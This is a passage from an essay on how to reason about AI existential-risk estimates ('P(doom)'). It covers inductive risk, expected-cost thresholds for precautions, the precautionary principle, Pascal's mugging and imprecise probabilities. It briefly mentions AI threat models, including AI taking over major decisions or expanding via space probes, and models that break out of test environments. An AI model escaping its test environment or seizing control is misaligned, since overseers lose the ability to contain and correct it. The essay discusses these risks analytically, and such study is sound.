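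They can avoid this by including all their doubts the first time. If the concerned expert can't decide whether her argument has a 20% or a 60% chance of being flawed, the two possibilities give totals of 77% and 41%. If she considers them equally likely, her estimate should be the average, 59%, which is what she got by using 40%. She therefore doesn't need another round just because she is unsure of the chance of a flaw, but she does if she has a new reason for doubt, such as a mistake a colleague has just found.

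Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the chance of a fatal flaw, as Giddings and Mangano's three did. If a skeptic has three independent arguments for a low risk, each with a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. Skeptics argue that AI will advance gradually, that engineers can fix its faults as they appear, and that killing everyone is extremely hard. But a sudden leap in AI's abilities would weaken all three arguments at once, so the chance that they fail together is probably well above 0.8%.

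## Does the size of the possible harm change how much evidence is needed?

Once an expert has allowed for flaws in her argument, somebody has to decide whether the resulting probability is high enough to act on. Concerned experts often say that nobody should wait for proof when extinction is at stake. Skeptics reply that a frightening claim needs as much evidence as any other. Philosophers of science have argued about a general version of this dispute since the 1950s.

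### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. A drug company, for example, should be surer that its medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than a factory needs to be that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question. Philosophers now use "inductive risk" to mean the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the harm each error would do.

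In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a probability high enough for one may be too low for another. On this view, an AI researcher who puts the existential risk from AI at 5% should report that figure and let governments decide how to respond.

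Rudner had already considered this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, so the same problem arises. That isn't very convincing, because someone can be 60% confident that it will rain without also accepting the hypothesis that 60% is the right figure.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, has a better answer to people who want to keep values out of science. She argues that scientists take risks with consequences for other people long before they have a result to report, for instance when they choose a method or classify unclear data. Her best-known example is a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which several groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Counting doubtful cases as cancer makes needless regulation more likely,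 while counting them as harmless makes continued exposure to a poison more likely. Nobody else can make these choices for the pathologist, and Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider what their mistakes might do. In her view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but a scientist can't call a tumor harmless because her employer would prefer it.

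AI evaluators face similar choices when they decide whether a model's odd behavior in a test was deception or confusion, and so do experts who answer surveys. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. Someone who believes only that extinction is "unlikely" has to turn that belief into a number before a minister can use it, and she can reasonably ask whether erring toward 1% or toward 5% would be worse. The safest course is to report the whole range and explain it.

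Wavell objected that Rudner's argument applies to hypotheses that people accept for medical or social purposes, not to those they accept purely to advance knowledge. This objection matters little here, since people quote P(doom) mostly to argue about what someone should do.

### Should the stakes change the probability itself?

Most philosophers say no. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of rain on Saturday and gets calls from two people, one planning a walk and the other an outdoor wedding. It makes sense for the wedding planner to rent a tent and the walker to do nothing, but the chance of rain is the same for both. If the forecaster told the wedding planner 50% because rain would be such a disaster, the planner would count the disaster twice, once in the probability and again when deciding about the tent. An expert who raises her estimate of extinction from 1% to 10% because extinction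 would be terrible makes the same mistake. She would also have trouble knowing which way to adjust, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer would have an equally good reason to lower the estimate.

Gowers once avoided thinking about AI risk because of what believing in it might require of him. Inflating an estimate of the risk so that people will act also bases a belief on its consequences, but in the opposite direction.

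A minority of philosophers, including Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, think that whether someone knows something depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In their standard example, a woman drives past her bank on a Friday, sees a long line, and remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. If little depends on it, most people would say she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If she would miss a vital payment because the bank was closed, it seems she doesn't know and ought to check, although her evidence is the same. Critics reply that she knows in both cases, but would be foolish not to check in the second.

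Even if pragmatic encroachment is right, it gives concerned experts only limited support. A skeptic who is 99.9% sure that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe might not be entitled to say he *knows* it won't, or to plan as if the matter were closed, but his estimate of the risk would still be 0.1%. A few philosophers think stakes affect probabilities too, but they have to explain how to avoid counting the harm twice. The stricter standard for knowledge also applies to someone who claims to know that superintelligence will kill everyone and wants a worldwide ban, because a needless ban would also do great harm.

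### A threshold for action

If stakes belong in the decision and not in the probability, the decision needs a rule for combining them. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes a particular precaution, *r* the proportion of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Without it, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*, and people also pay *C*. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when

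*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

This is where the minister's threshold of 1 in 80,000 came from, and Gowers's eight million lives came from the same kind of multiplication.

For a fuller example, imagine a country of 100 million people that will spend up to $10 million to save a life, which is roughly the figure US agencies use. The loss if everyone dies is then $1,000 trillion. A program of compulsory safety tests would cost $50 billion and remove 5% of the risk. It is worth having if the risk is above

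$50 billion / (0.05 × $1,000 trillion) = 0.1%.

Economists have made more careful versions of this calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, first multiplies a 1% risk of death by $10 million to get $100,000 per American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. He then asks how much a society should spend if it cares only about people now alive. In his central case, there is a 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's income during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

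If the risk is only 0.1%, however, the best amount to spend is nothing. In the central case, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of protection. With a tenth of that risk, it buys about 30 cents' worth, and further dollars buy even less. Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the risk between 0% and 2%, how much of it money could remove, and several other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

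These results depend heavily on how much spending on safety would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones assumed a wide range of values for this and treated them all as equally likely. The $10 million figure is also less certain than it looks, because it comes mostly from what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. Still, a skeptic who accepts a 1% risk but rejects any large spending on safety must believe the spending would achieve very little.

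In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's own methods to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They consider ten years of precautions that would cost under $400 billion and, in their judgment, cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, and after a steep discount for benefits that arrive ten years later, those lives are worth $646 billion. The package would still break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points. But the result gives little information about AI in particular, since most of the money would go to preventing pandemics and at most about $10 billion to AI.

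### The costs of needless caution

The test program in the imaginary country has costs outside its budget. Suppose it slows the development of new medicines, so that 20,000 people die who would have lived, a loss valued at $200 billion, and also costs $250 billion in economic growth. Adding these losses to the budget brings the total cost to $500 billion and raises the threshold from 0.1% to 1%. The table applies both thresholds to some of the estimates in the debate, treating each estimate as the chance that everyone in the country dies.

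| Estimate of the risk | Value of removing 5% of it | Worth $50 billion? | Worth $500 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (LeCun's ceiling) | $5 billion | No | No |
| 0.12% (skeptics in 2023) | $60 billion | Yes | No |
| 5% (AI researchers in 2023) | $2.5 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 20% (concerned group in 2023) | $10 trillion | Yes | Yes |

The skeptics' and the concerned group's estimates differed by a factor of more than 150, but both groups should want the program if its only cost is the $50 billion. They would disagree about the expensive version. Any estimate from 5% to 20% would lead to the same two decisions.

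Precautions can also do harm that is harder to express in money. If only the largest companies can afford the tests, the rules may leave very few companies in control of AI, and a worldwide ban might require governments to monitor computing everywhere. At worst, precautions against one existential catastrophe could cause another, such as a permanent dictatorship. If the risk from AI is 1%, a program that removes 5% of it lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. A 1 in 2,000 chance that the program itself creates an equally bad dictatorship would cancel out that benefit.

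Officials who spend time on superintelligence also have less time for fraud, discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that warnings about extinction don't make ordinary readers care less about such harms, but a legislature can pass only so many laws in a year, and whatever it drops should be counted in *C*.

A precaution can also fail to reduce the risk. If a pause in one country just moves the work to less careful developers elsewhere, *r* is zero or negative, and no estimate of the danger is high enough to justify the pause. Marks says companies use this argument to justify continuing to build.

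The most that society could lose through caution is advanced AI itself. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones weighed the economic growth it might bring against a chance of extinction. In one version of the model, as summarized by Markus Academy (2023), a society would do best to run a risky AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. This version assumes that every doubling of income is worth the same, however rich people already are. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include economic growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting such a gamble.

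Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how much the acceptable risk depends on that assumption about income. They suppose that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year if it didn't kill everyone at once. If each doubling of income is worth the same, society should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as most studies of people's choices suggest, the limit falls to 0.28%. If it loses value faster still, but within the range they consider reasonable, the limit is about 0.001%. The acceptable risk therefore changes by a factor of roughly 40,000 while the evidence about AI stays the same. Two experts with the same P(doom) could disagree about building superintelligence because they disagree about how much extra income benefits people who are already well off.

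Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people should be willing to give up to avoid even the small risk that LeCun sees. Their answer, at least 10% every year, is too high because it assumes that AI has already taken over all major decisions and then has about a 2% chance of causing extinction. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, mainly because, in their reconstruction of his view, AI almost certainly never takes over.

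### Counting only people now alive

Many people doubt that the loss of unborn generations should count in these calculations, and most of the people Schubert and colleagues questioned gave it little weight. The case for spending money on safety doesn't depend on counting it. Jones's figure of 15.8% excludes future people, and rises to 29.5% if one future generation as large as the present one is included. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about four-fifths of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, which exceeds the $400 billion cost.

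The case for a long delay is much more sensitive to who counts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with AI-designed medicine they would have about 1,400, because they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never having it, a launch raises average life expectancy as long as

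(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't say that anyone should accept a 97% risk. He acknowledges that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and when he accounts for this, the best launch date is later. When he also assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Old and sick people would benefit from a shorter pause than young and healthy people would. Jones also found that medical benefits can justify more risk. He told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that if AI halved death rates, the extinction risk people should accept would rise from 4% to at least 25%.

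Suppose AI would end all death from disease and old age, and a government postpones it by a year. About 62 million people, or 0.8% of humanity, die in that year. If every death counts equally and only people now alive matter, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.8 percentage points. An expert who puts the risk at 20% needs to believe that the year would bring it below 19.2%. An expert who puts it at 0.12% can't justify the delay even if it would remove the risk completely. But if AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, a reduction of just over 0.008 points would be enough, and the second expert might favor the delay too.

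If we count everyone who might ever live, the loss from an existential catastrophe is so large that even very long delays can be worthwhile. But the same reasoning makes extremely small probabilities seem to justify almost anything, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

### Who has to prove what?

In 2023, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, said that few machine learning researchers had a confident argument that AI would turn out well. Many seemed to him to assume that it would, and that nothing needed to change until overwhelming evidence showed otherwise. He thought the field's behavior was hard to reconcile with surveys in which about half of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

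Bensinger thinks part of the trouble is that people use the word "conservative" in two senses, as Fermi and Szilard did. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, someone who forecasts a toll bridge's income is conservative if she assumes half as many people as expected will drive across. The engineer who designs the bridge is conservative if he assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. A researcher who predicts that AI will change little is conservative in the forecaster's sense, but that is no reason to build AI as though the prediction were certain.

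But many researchers who give such figures probably don't hold them firmly. Those who put almost no weight on abstract arguments about future machines may think nobody has yet given them a reason to expect disaster.

Richard Yetter Chappell's essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* tries to justify caution about AI with as few assumptions as possible. He often can't tell whether other philosophers who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think people may ignore a non-negligible risk, and he finds both positions unreasonable. He argues that nobody can be more than 99% confident that superintelligence won't arrive within five years, and that nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. He thinks this is enough to warrant urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open what the precautions should be.

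A commenter on the essay replied that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, that whoever makes them bears the burden of proof, and that nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. The last point is a fair objection to *r*, but it is weaker now that researchers can study models that break out of test environments. The burden-of-proof point is less helpful, because each side thinks the other is making the extraordinary claim.

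As in Rudner's argument, the burden of proof in law depends on the decision and how bad a mistake would be. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. These rules determine what to decide when the evidence is inconclusive, but they are not evidence about whether the defendant is guilty or the drug is safe.

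Under the same approach, the amount of evidence needed depends on the proposal about AI. Chappell's 1% is the chance that a dangerous technology arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If the technology then had a 10% chance of causing disaster, the overall chance would be 0.1%, which is just high enough to justify the $50 billion program and far too low to justify the $500 billion one. So his argument works well for research and cheap precautions, but someone who wants a worldwide ban needs stronger evidence. A company that wants to release a system it can't recall also has a heavy burden of proof, because the people who would suffer from its mistake haven't agreed to the risk.

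### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the weak form of the precautionary principle holds that governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a version of it. Hardly anyone objects to this form, since it only rules out waiting for certainty, which the threshold formula doesn't require either.

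The strong form of the precautionary principle holds that people should not go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids everything, including precaution. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones, so a strict rule would forbid both quick and slow approval. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to guide decisions only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Applied to AI, it forbids building superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and also forbids a ban, which might lead to millions of deaths and help a dictator.

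Defenders of precaution reply that irreversible harm deserves special weight, and Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for irreversible and catastrophic risks. An example shows why. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of bringing $100 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of doing $500 billion in damage that nobody can undo. Releasing it at once is worth

0.9 × $100 billion − 0.1 × $500 billion = $40 billion

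on average. Now suppose that a year's delay would cost $10 billion and reveal whether the system is safe. The company could then release it only if it is, and waiting would be worth $90 billion − $10 billion = $80 billion. If the company could instead shut down a bad system after only $20 billion in damage, releasing it at once would be worth $88 billion, and it would be better not to wait.

The extra reason for caution is that people could learn something before taking an irreversible step. If the year of tests revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only $30 billion, less than an immediate release. So a concerned expert who asks for a pause should be able to say what people would learn during it. A skeptic who expects engineers to fix problems as they appear should be able to explain why they would still have the chance to do so after the first serious problem.

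Both pausing and continuing AI development can cause irreversible losses. During a pause, people may die of diseases that AI might have helped cure. But the survivors can end a pause that turns out to be pointless, while nobody would be left to correct a mistake that kills everyone. This difference favors a temporary pause over a permanent ban, particularly a ban whose enforcers might never give up their powers.

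Bostrom's model includes a version of such tests, in which developers repeatedly test a finished system, launch it fairly soon if it keeps passing, and keep working on it if it fails. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the expected result, as long as the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a system fails.

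## When is a risk too improbable, or its probability too poorly founded, to act on?

Multiplying the chance of an outcome by its size gives sensible advice about medicines and safety tests, but strange advice when someone can make the outcome as large as they like. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a man who stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and asks for his wallet. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. He says he has magical powers and will repay Pascal tomorrow in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is

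1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days.

He can't find a mistake in the sum and hands over his wallet.

In Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky invented in 2007, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over money. Assigning the threat a lower probability doesn't help the victim, because the mugger can name a larger number. People who dismiss AI risk often say that the argument for acting on it has the same form, because extinction would be so bad that any chance of it seems to be enough.

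Pascal could reply that another stranger might reward him for keeping his wallet, so the two tiny chances cancel out. But they have to cancel almost exactly. The mugger points out that his promise must be at least slight evidence that he will pay, and with a prize this large, slight evidence is enough to justify handing over the wallet.

### What it costs to refuse

Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can outweigh any moderate outcome that is certain. The simplest way to avoid it is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this approach in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that people should treat such probabilities as zero.

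Defenders of ignoring very small probabilities disagree about what counts as very small. In the 18th century the Comte de Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, just high enough to justify refusing Bostrom's mugger. LeCun's estimate of the risk from AI is below Buffon's threshold, so people using that threshold could ignore the risk if he is right. Hardly any estimate in the debate is low enough to ignore under Monton's.

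*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that the result also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A 5% risk of catastrophe can be divided into thousands of more specific scenarios, and if each has less than a one in 10,000 chance, a follower of Buffon could ignore them one by one until no risk remained. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep either leads back to fanaticism or has another serious drawback. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) adds that people who ignore improbable outcomes can't distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad result from a far worse one. They would have no reason to cut a risk from just under their threshold to a thousandth of that, even if doing so required no sacrifice.

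*Expected Value Fanaticism*, an online essay about these problems, also considers discounting possibilities that we know to be false. Pascal could then ignore the mugger's promise because he *knows* the man has no magical powers, whatever their exact probability. That seems right about the mugger, but it doesn't help with AI, because the two sides disagree about whether anyone knows that AI is safe.

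Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risky choices has an unpleasant consequence. They imagine you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers 100 years at 99.9% of the previous probability. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and barely reduces your chances, so refusing any of them seems timid. But after about 700 exchanges you have only an even chance of living any longer, and after 50,000 your chance is below one in 10²¹.

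A theory can have one of three implications for the devil's offers. The first is that you should accept every exchange, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second is that you should refuse at some point, even though the next exchange would barely lower the probability of winning and the prize could be as large as you like. The third is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

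Refusing at some point can require rejecting a clear improvement, even though it looks like the most sensible of these options. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000 when it works, but in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it partly fails and saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who holds a timid theory can prefer the original machine, but then has to reject one of the improvements.

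One could explain the refusal by saying that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy lives add very little. But then the importance of helping people here could depend on what happened in distant galaxies. If trillions of creatures had flourished there long ago, the world might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would achieve almost nothing.

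Hayden Wilkinson thinks these implications are so bad that it is better to accept fanaticism. In his best-known argument, someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let her choices today depend on how well people lived in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, even though she can't affect their lives. She may even have to make a choice that she knows she would reject after studying their history, whatever she learned. This is a good objection to some ways of rejecting fanaticism, but it doesn't establish fanaticism. Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the general principles behind this argument and the one about galaxies also contradict fanaticism. Only restricted versions of the principles support it, and every remaining consistent position is strange.

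Philosophers therefore have no agreed way to deal with tiny chances of enormous outcomes. People who argue for acting on AI risk need one only if their argument depends on such chances.

### Is AI risk a mugging?

A house fire is improbable in any one year, but buying insurance against it isn't Pascalian. The table shows the expected deaths from AI at three levels of risk, counting only the eight billion people now alive. It also shows the value of a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk, with each life valued at $1 million.

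| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | $40 trillion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $80 million |

At a probability of 5%, the argument for precaution is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning about a large danger, and it doesn't depend on unborn generations or tiny probabilities. That is still true at 0.01%. At one in 10 million, the precaution would be worth about the cost of a modest research program. Governments sensibly track asteroids to guard against even smaller chances of extinction, because the tracking is cheap.

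If someone who puts the risk at one in 10 million also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, the expected loss rises from 800 lives to a billion, and the same tiny probability seems to justify stopping AI research everywhere. That argument does resemble the mugger's, because the number of possible future people is so large that the probability hardly matters.

Whether the charge of Pascalian reasoning is fair depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is what the two sides disagree about. A skeptic with good reasons to put it at one in 10 million can fairly accuse others of letting the stakes outweigh the evidence, but the accusation doesn't show that the probability is that low. A concerned expert who puts it at 10% can reject the charge, but if she adds that a worldwide ban would be right even at one in a trillion, she has started to use Pascalian reasoning.

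The mugger also uses Pascal's fallibility against him, saying that Pascal must be very confident in his ability to recognize a liar. Experts should allow for flaws in their arguments, but that doesn't oblige Pascal to take the offer seriously. He can admit a one in a thousand chance that his reasoning about muggers is faulty and still think that, even if it is, magical repayment is absurdly improbable. A skeptic about AI could similarly argue that catastrophe would be very unlikely even if his main argument were wrong, but he has more to explain than Pascal does, because AI systems already exist and companies are trying to make them surpass people.

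### The risk and one person's share of it

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is much larger than the chance that any one person prevents it. Suppose the risk is 10%, and 10,000 researchers working for a decade would lower it to 9%. On average, each researcher would lower the risk by one in a million. Multiplied by eight billion lives, that is 8,000 lives saved per researcher in expectation.

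If each researcher ignored her contribution because one in a million is too small to matter, nobody would do the work, and humanity would face a percentage point of risk that it could have removed. Voters face the same problem. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, yet few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* uses this comparison to defend work on existential risks. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* also presents the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that people can ignore tiny probabilities and still have reason to protect the distant future.

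But the comparison with voting has a limit. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible beliefs about humanity's long future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act could change it, rather than on a claim to magical powers. If any chance of affecting the future is enough to act on, almost any act could become a duty.

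The researcher can explain how her work might reduce the risk, and her one in a million is her share of an effect the whole group could plausibly have. Nobody can say whether buying the pint makes extinction more or less likely. Many people who want to help with AI safety are somewhere between these cases. Someone whose project could as easily speed up dangerous AI as make it safer can't multiply a tiny chance of success by eight billion and leave out the chance of doing harm.

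### Probabilities with little behind them

Estimates of 5% to 20% for AI risk are large enough to matter, but they have far less evidence behind them than the tiny chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact. Discounting small probabilities does not solve the problem of weak evidence.

An expert in this position could use imprecise probability, which replaces a single number with a range or set of probabilities when the evidence doesn't support one number. In the following example, someone who can say only that the risk lies between 0.1% and 20% chooses between three policies. "Danger" means that AI will cause a catastrophe if people carry on as they are. The losses are in arbitrary units, and the policies reduce the expected loss from the danger without removing it.

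| | No danger | Danger | Expected, risk 0.1% | Expected, risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | −1,000 | −1 | −200 |
| Require tests | −1 | −901 | −1.9 | −181 |
| Long pause | −10 | −510 | −10.5 | −110 |

Carrying on is best if the risk is below 1%, testing is best between 1% and 2.25%, and a pause is best above that. Each policy is best at some probability in the range, so a rule that permits any such policy permits all three. The range is an honest description of the evidence, but it doesn't help the government choose among them.

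Adam Elga has a further objection to imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the chance that a law will pass is between 10% and 80%. A bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $15 if the law fails and loses $10 if it passes, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. She may refuse the first because the law might be 80% likely to pass, and the second because it might be only 10% likely. But taking both would have earned her $5 whether or not the law passed. Defenders of imprecise probability have proposed rules that avoid this, but they disagree about which to adopt.

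Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, gives a definite answer without using probabilities. In the table, that option is the long pause, because losing 510 is better than losing 901 or 1,000. It would still be the long pause if the chance of danger were one in a trillion, so maximin can be even more extreme than the mugger's argument.

The answer also changes if someone adds another terrible possibility. Suppose a pause might help a dictator take power permanently, at a loss of 1,010. The pause now has the worst possible outcome, so maximin recommends tests instead, however improbable the dictatorship is. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, tried to prevent such results by limiting when people should use the rule. They should use it only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, face an outcome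 they can't accept, and are considering only realistic outcomes. AI may meet the first condition, but people who hope it will cure their illnesses care a great deal about the gains.

### Policies for many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the numbers altogether, prefer policies that help whether or not superintelligence turns out to be dangerous. Their examples include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defenses against cyberattacks. They warn that drastic restrictions, such as allowing only a few companies to build advanced AI, could leave society more fragile if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

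This is a good way to choose what to do first. Better cyber defenses would have been useful in the summer of 2026 regardless of anyone's P(doom), so nobody has to settle the argument about extinction before paying for them.

But some precautions are worthwhile only if the risk is high. Suppose that in the example above, governments could also repair vulnerable software. This gains 1 unit if there is no danger and reduces the loss to 980 if there is. Repairing the software is better than carrying on in both cases, so everyone should support it. But at a risk of 20%, its expected loss is about 195, compared with 110 for the long pause. A government that adopted only policies that help whether or not there is danger would repair the software and leave most of the danger in place. By rejecting the pause, it would be acting as if the risk were low, which would be reasonable if pausing would do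 more harm than the table assumes.

The table also assumes that people know what could happen and lack only the probabilities. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory, doubts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that they know even this much about AI systems that design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. At an AI safety event in October 2026, he joined a working group to list the conditions under which companies should let this process begin. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others suggested conditions ranging from fixing security holes to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

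Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a far more capable version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. A third possibility is AI whose concepts are beyond human understanding, so that asking people what they want would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Fixing security holes might help a lot with the first kind of AI but hardly at all with the third. Conitzer knows of no good framework for judging which kind is likely, and wants one before anyone starts the process.

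A lack of understanding doesn't make catastrophe likely. As Conitzer notes, the process could also fizzle out. But he is right that nobody can say it is safe without knowing what it would produce, and anyone who is sure it would be fatal should be less confident for the same reason.

### How far people agree on what to do

Two probability estimates support the same decision if they fall on the same side of a policy's threshold. One skeptic in the 2023 collaboration told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". Another objected to the group labels because he also considered himself concerned about the risk.

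That agreement probably covers fewer measures than the remark suggests. In the example with three policies, an estimate of 1% is just enough to justify tests, while 25% justifies a long pause. A measure is justified under both estimates only if it imposes a fairly small burden or is very effective.

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could soon progress faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the automation of AI research. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

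The signatories' comments differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google argued that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Someone who expects AI to be like electricity and someone who fears extinction can both want a way to slow down. The signatories ask for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". Preparing the tools requires giving up much less than using them, so it is worthwhile at a lower level of risk. The limited request also makes the statement easy to sign, so the signatures don't show how many signatories would support a slowdown when the time came.

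Surveys suggest that caution about speed is common even among optimists. In University College London's 2024 survey of AI researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the reverse, yet about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% favored it (Tech Brew, 2025). Sandle also reported a majority for slowing or stopping the most advanced work in November 2026. But that majority would include both someone who wants six more months of testing and someone who wants a permanent ban, so it is not evidence of majority support for a halt.

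In a survey reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% of the national security practitioners surveyed thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing for continued American leadership in AI. "Catastrophe" need not mean extinction here, but the question is more useful to a government than another P(doom), because the answers show whether respondents think the risk is too high for a particular policy.

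### The case against slowing

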